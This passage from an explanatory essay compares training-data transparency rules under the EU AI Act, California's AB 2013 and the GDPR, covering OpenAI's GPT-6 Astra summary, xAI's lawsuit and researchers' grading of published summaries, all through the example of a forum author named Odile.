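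The AI Office could not enforce any of this for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand corrections and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for a bad summary, compared with up to €400 million for ignoring access requests under the GDPR.

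The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a complaint tool. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered copyright as well as security. No fine over a training-data summary appears to be public.

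The office checks whether a developer has completed the template correctly, but it does not investigate whether a particular text was in the training set. If Odile complained that a company had left out the list of domains, the office could order the company to add it. She would have to go to a data-protection authority to complain that the company had used her post.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI that is "publicly available to Californians for use" to post documentation about their training data on their websites (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026, *Trade Secrets 2026*). The law calls for a high-level summary in twelve categories, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the types of data, when the developer collected and first used the data, how it cleaned the data, and whether it used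 synthetic data.

California does not provide a template or require a list of domains, but it requires more direct answers than the EU on some points. Developers must state whether their datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they bought or licensed the datasets. The EU template mentions personal data only as an example of what a developer could include when describing a dataset.

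The question about personal information is of limited use to someone like Odile. AB 2013 takes its definition from California's consumer privacy law, which protects residents of the state and, unlike the GDPR, generally excludes information that people have lawfully made public themselves. A developer that trained on millions of signed forum posts might therefore argue that it can answer no.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) uses the example of an illustrator who wonders whether xAI's chatbot Grok trained on one of her drawings. A summary might give her a dataset and a collection period to check, but AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, found OpenAI's disclosure even less specific. OpenAI listed public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic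 data, and data from users and human labellers, a description that would fit many large developers.

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak and is too vague. In Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI is quoted as saying that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" for developing and training models like its own.

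xAI asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the state from enforcing the law against it during the lawsuit, but Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 5 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI was entitled to sue because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, but its trade-secret claim was too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

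Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that the judge held only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California told the court the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency. The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, so developers still have to comply.

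### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model's release in the EU, and follows the Commission's template. OpenAI trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video. The most recent data was from August 2026. OpenAI names its crawler as GPTBot, links to information on how website operators can recognise it, and identifies three of its earlier models that generated synthetic data.

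The answers about sources are much less specific. OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, and does not say which of the archive's many snapshots it used. It says only that private datasets from third parties cover a diverse set of domains and contexts. The template has a yes-or-no question about commercial licences from rightsholders, but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and described broad partnerships that may include access to archives.

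The template calls for a list of domains, but OpenAI gives categories such as research repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". Odile's forum might belong in the last category, along with much of the web. These categories do not look like the list the template describes, however one reads the 10% rule.

OpenAI gives the collection period as approximately March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015. The earliest pages must therefore have come from someone else's crawl, and OpenAI does not identify whose. Odile's post from 2012 could still be included, because a crawler could have copied the page at any time while it was online.

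In the section on user data, OpenAI answers no to the question about interactions with the model and yes to the one about its other products. It explains that it may train its models, including GPT-6 Astra, on what people type into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, depending on their settings. A reader who stopped at the first answer could easily conclude that OpenAI does not train on conversations. OpenAI says that it filters the data to reduce personal information, but gives no figures. It does not say how long it keeps the data, and the template has no question about this.

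### How researchers scored the summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a method for grading summaries. They divided the template into 242 items, scored each 0, 0.5 or 1, and gave more weight to the items they considered important. The results form a transparency grade, which measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, which measures whether people can find and understand it well enough to act on it.

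A search in January 2026 found no public summaries of training data from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. It found four from other organisations, and a similar document from Microsoft that was not labelled as a summary under the AI Act.

| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% | Every field completed, including those that did not apply |
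| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% | Only licensed data, about which the template asks little |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% | Good information on public datasets; a missing field on synthetic data |
| Bielik v3, SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% | Sources partly in external papers |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% | Missing sections, and a general statement about obeying privacy law in place of a factual answer |

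A high grade means that a developer completed the template well, but the summary may still contain little information. Bria's summary scored well, although the template does not require the company to identify its licensors. The usefulness of the scraped-data section was marked "not applicable" for Apertus and SmolLM3, which suggests that neither developer ran its own crawler and so had no domains to list. Bielik did have scraped data to describe, and its summary scored only 51% for usefulness in that section. The weights reflect the researchers' judgement, and one researcher did the scoring while another checked it.

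Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which now grades new summaries on its website. According to its *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab had found 80 summaries by December 2026 and graded 64. Only 11 received a B or better for usefulness, and none came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or Microsoft. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The best grades went to Pleias, a small French developer.

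The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks should have a summary but for which it found none. This number is preliminary, because one summary can cover several versions of a model, and it is sometimes unclear whether a new version needs its own. The lab may also have missed some summaries. Maynard notes in *EU AI Act Training Transparency* that nobody maintains an official register, and developers publish the documents in different places and formats.

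The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) describes the most common faults in developers' public summaries. None of the developers named the specific websites they crawled. Most named Common Crawl without giving the version, so readers cannot tell which pages may have been included. Some wrote that they "may" use a particular filter, which leaves open whether they used it for the model in question.

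### The laws side by side

| | GDPR notice | GDPR access request | AI Act summary | AB 2013 summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns | The people in the data, or the public where individual notice would take disproportionate effort | The person who asks | Everyone | Everyone |
| About what | Personal data | That person's own data | All training data for a general-purpose model | All training data for generative AI open to Californians |
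| Level of detail | Purposes and categories of data | A copy of the data and the details of its use | Large public datasets, broad size ranges and top domains | A high-level description of the datasets |
| Lineage | The source | Any available information on the source; named recipients | Datasets, crawlers and domains, but not pages | Sources or owners of datasets, and dates of first use |
| Retention | The period, or how the controller decides it | The same | Nothing | Nothing |
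| Who can enforce | Data-protection authorities, and people in court | The same | The AI Office | The state, probably through its attorney general |
| What Odile learns | That the company trains on public web pages, if she finds its notice | Whether it holds her post, and perhaps where it got it | Whether her forum is among the largest sites it scraped, if it lists them | What kinds of source it used |

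A summary gives Odile much less information about her post than a good answer to an access request would, but it can help her decide where to send the request, which she would otherwise have to guess. The 80 summaries that the AI Accountability Lab found come from 28 organisations. Each summary should include contact details; OpenAI's gives the address of its Irish company. Odile could start with developers whose summaries name Common Crawl, look up her forum in the archive's public index, and send them the page's URL.

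The link between the two laws is weaker than it could be. If a company's list of top domains includes Odile's forum, she learns only that the company copied something from it. If the forum is not listed, it may be too small to make the list, or the company may have got it through Common Crawl, so she can't conclude that nobody used her post.

The requirement to publish a summary also does not cover many models that use personal data. The Danish grant agency's planned system for checking applications was not a general-purpose model, so the agency would not have had to publish a summary of the 3,000 applications, and only the GDPR required it to tell the applicants.

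### An argument for copying data-protection law

Someone who finds the published summaries too vague might want lawmakers to copy more of the GDPR, for instance by giving people a right to ask about any training data that affects them. The argument has four premises:

1. People affected by AI training have a claim to know about it.
2. Knowing about it lets them act.
3. Legal duties on developers produce that knowledge.
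4. Training is similar enough to the uses of data for which data-protection law was made.

The first premise has a firm legal basis in the EU for personal data, because the Charter makes access to one's own data part of a fundamental right. For other training data, lawmakers need another reason. Copyright holders can argue that they cannot enforce their rights against uses they don't know about. The Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, makes a broader case for California's law in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about systems that are becoming part of life online, and that people need this information as consumers and citizens.

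xAI's lawsuit provides the main objection. A company may have spent a great deal on choosing its data, and a competitor could copy those choices from a public document. This is a good reason to keep some details private. The Commission accepted it when it left the exact mix of sources out of its template. But it limits how much people can learn and does not refute their claim to learn anything. It also counts for less against individual answers, which each reveal little about the corpus. A developer that cares most about secrecy should therefore prefer to answer Odile privately.

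### Whether knowing helps

In 2017, the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale made the best-known objection to the second premise while writing about explanations of automated decisions. They argued that individual rights burden those least able to use them, because most people lack the time, money and expertise. Odile has to suspect that a company used her post, find the page's address, write the request, judge whether the answer is complete and complain if it is not. At half an hour per request, writing to all 28 organisations would take her 14 hours, not counting the time to read the replies.

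Defenders of individual rights can reply that a few people's requests sometimes help many others. Matthias Marx's request to Clearview led to an order from Hamburg's data-protection authority, and the Uber and Ola drivers won their cases with a union's support. Article 80 of the GDPR also lets people ask a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf. This reply is convincing for people who belong to an organised group or have an unusually clear grievance. Odile has no such group or grievance, so she depends on someone else taking an interest in her forum.

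The objection applies much less to notices, because recipients do not have to find the company first. When Bisnode e-mailed people in Poland about its database, about 13% of them objected. Probably few of them would have found the company on their own.

A public summary shifts the work of examining training data from individuals to journalists, researchers and campaign groups, who are better equipped to do it but still need specific information. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that data transparency policies often miss their aims because lawmakers have paid too little attention to research on what makes disclosures effective. They compare the policies to nutrition labels, which also depend on readers being able to use the information.

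Orr argues that even a detailed list of contents would not be enough, because it would show what a developer included but not why, and people need the reasons to challenge the choice. For example, developers do not disclose how their crawlers decide which pages to copy first. Research on crawlers shows that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions, which affects whose writing a model learns from.

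Data-protection law answers part of this. A developer relying on legitimate interest must state that interest, and a regulator can demand the developer's assessment weighing it against people's rights. But the developer would not have to tell Odile why it chose her forum over another. One can also fairly reply to Orr that contents and reasons are not alternatives, because if a developer explained its selection rules without disclosing the sites, nobody outside could check whether it had followed them.

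### Whether duties produce knowledge

More evidence bears on the third premise than on the others, and much of it is unfavourable. After more than eight years of the GDPR, many organisations still answer access requests incompletely, and the largest AI developers have mostly received grades of C and D for their summaries. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published summaries in early 2026, although the duty had applied since August 2025.

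However, the approach of enforcement seems to have made a difference. The researchers found four labelled summaries in January 2026. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by 7 August and 80 by December. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Some of the increase must come from new models and better searching, but the timing seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

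So far, the documents published to meet the deadline contain little information. Lawmakers could ask for more specific facts, which sometimes works. OpenAI gave its crawler's name where the template asked for it. But the template asks just as clearly for a list of domains, and OpenAI gave categories instead. Specific requirements therefore depend on a regulator willing to reject vague answers, and the AI Office has had only four months to show whether it will do so.

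Developers can object that detailed disclosure is too burdensome. Writing to millions of people individually would be a real burden, and the GDPR already makes an exception for it, but publishing a list of domain names seems much less burdensome. At 20 characters each, 200,000 domain names would be about four megabytes, and a developer that ran the crawl should be able to generate the list from its own records. Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative received far better grades than OpenAI with far less money, though they may have had simpler data to describe.

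For a large developer, the main expense of a public summary probably comes after publication. Orr observes that copyright lawsuits have given companies a reason to stay vague. Naming a newspaper's domain would give the newspaper's lawyers useful evidence. This risk explains the vague answers but is a poor argument against the duty to publish summaries, since the AI Act requires them partly so that people can enforce their rights.

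### Training data that is not about anyone

The last premise is the most doubtful, because much training data is not personal. Weather records, mathematical proofs and most computer code contain no information about identifiable people. A novel is not usually information about its author either, apart from her name on the cover. Under the GDPR, or a law that copied its definition of personal data, a novelist who made an access request might receive her name and a few biographical lines but learn nothing about the developer's use of the novel's text, which is what she wanted to ask about.

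Lawmakers could copy the procedure and change who can use it. The Commission has already sketched such a rule in its explanatory notice, which recommends that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they scraped and trained on protected content from a domain not listed in the summary. The novelist could ask about her publisher's website, and Odile, as the author of her post, might be able to ask about her forum. The developer would not need to work out whether the text was about anyone. But this is only a recommendation, so the developer can ignore the request, and there is no one-month deadline or right to a copy.

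Even with a new definition, AI training would also differ from older uses of data because developers do not need to know whose data they hold, whereas a bank keeps its records by customer. Copying the right of access would therefore not be enough unless developers also had to keep the address of each web page they used.

The similarity is much stronger when a company trains on its own customers' data. A developer that trains on chats knows which accounts most of them came from and can message the account holders. Under the AI Act, the developer only has to state whether it used such data and which products the data came from. For details about personal data, the Commission's FAQ refers people to the company's privacy statement, which the GDPR already required.
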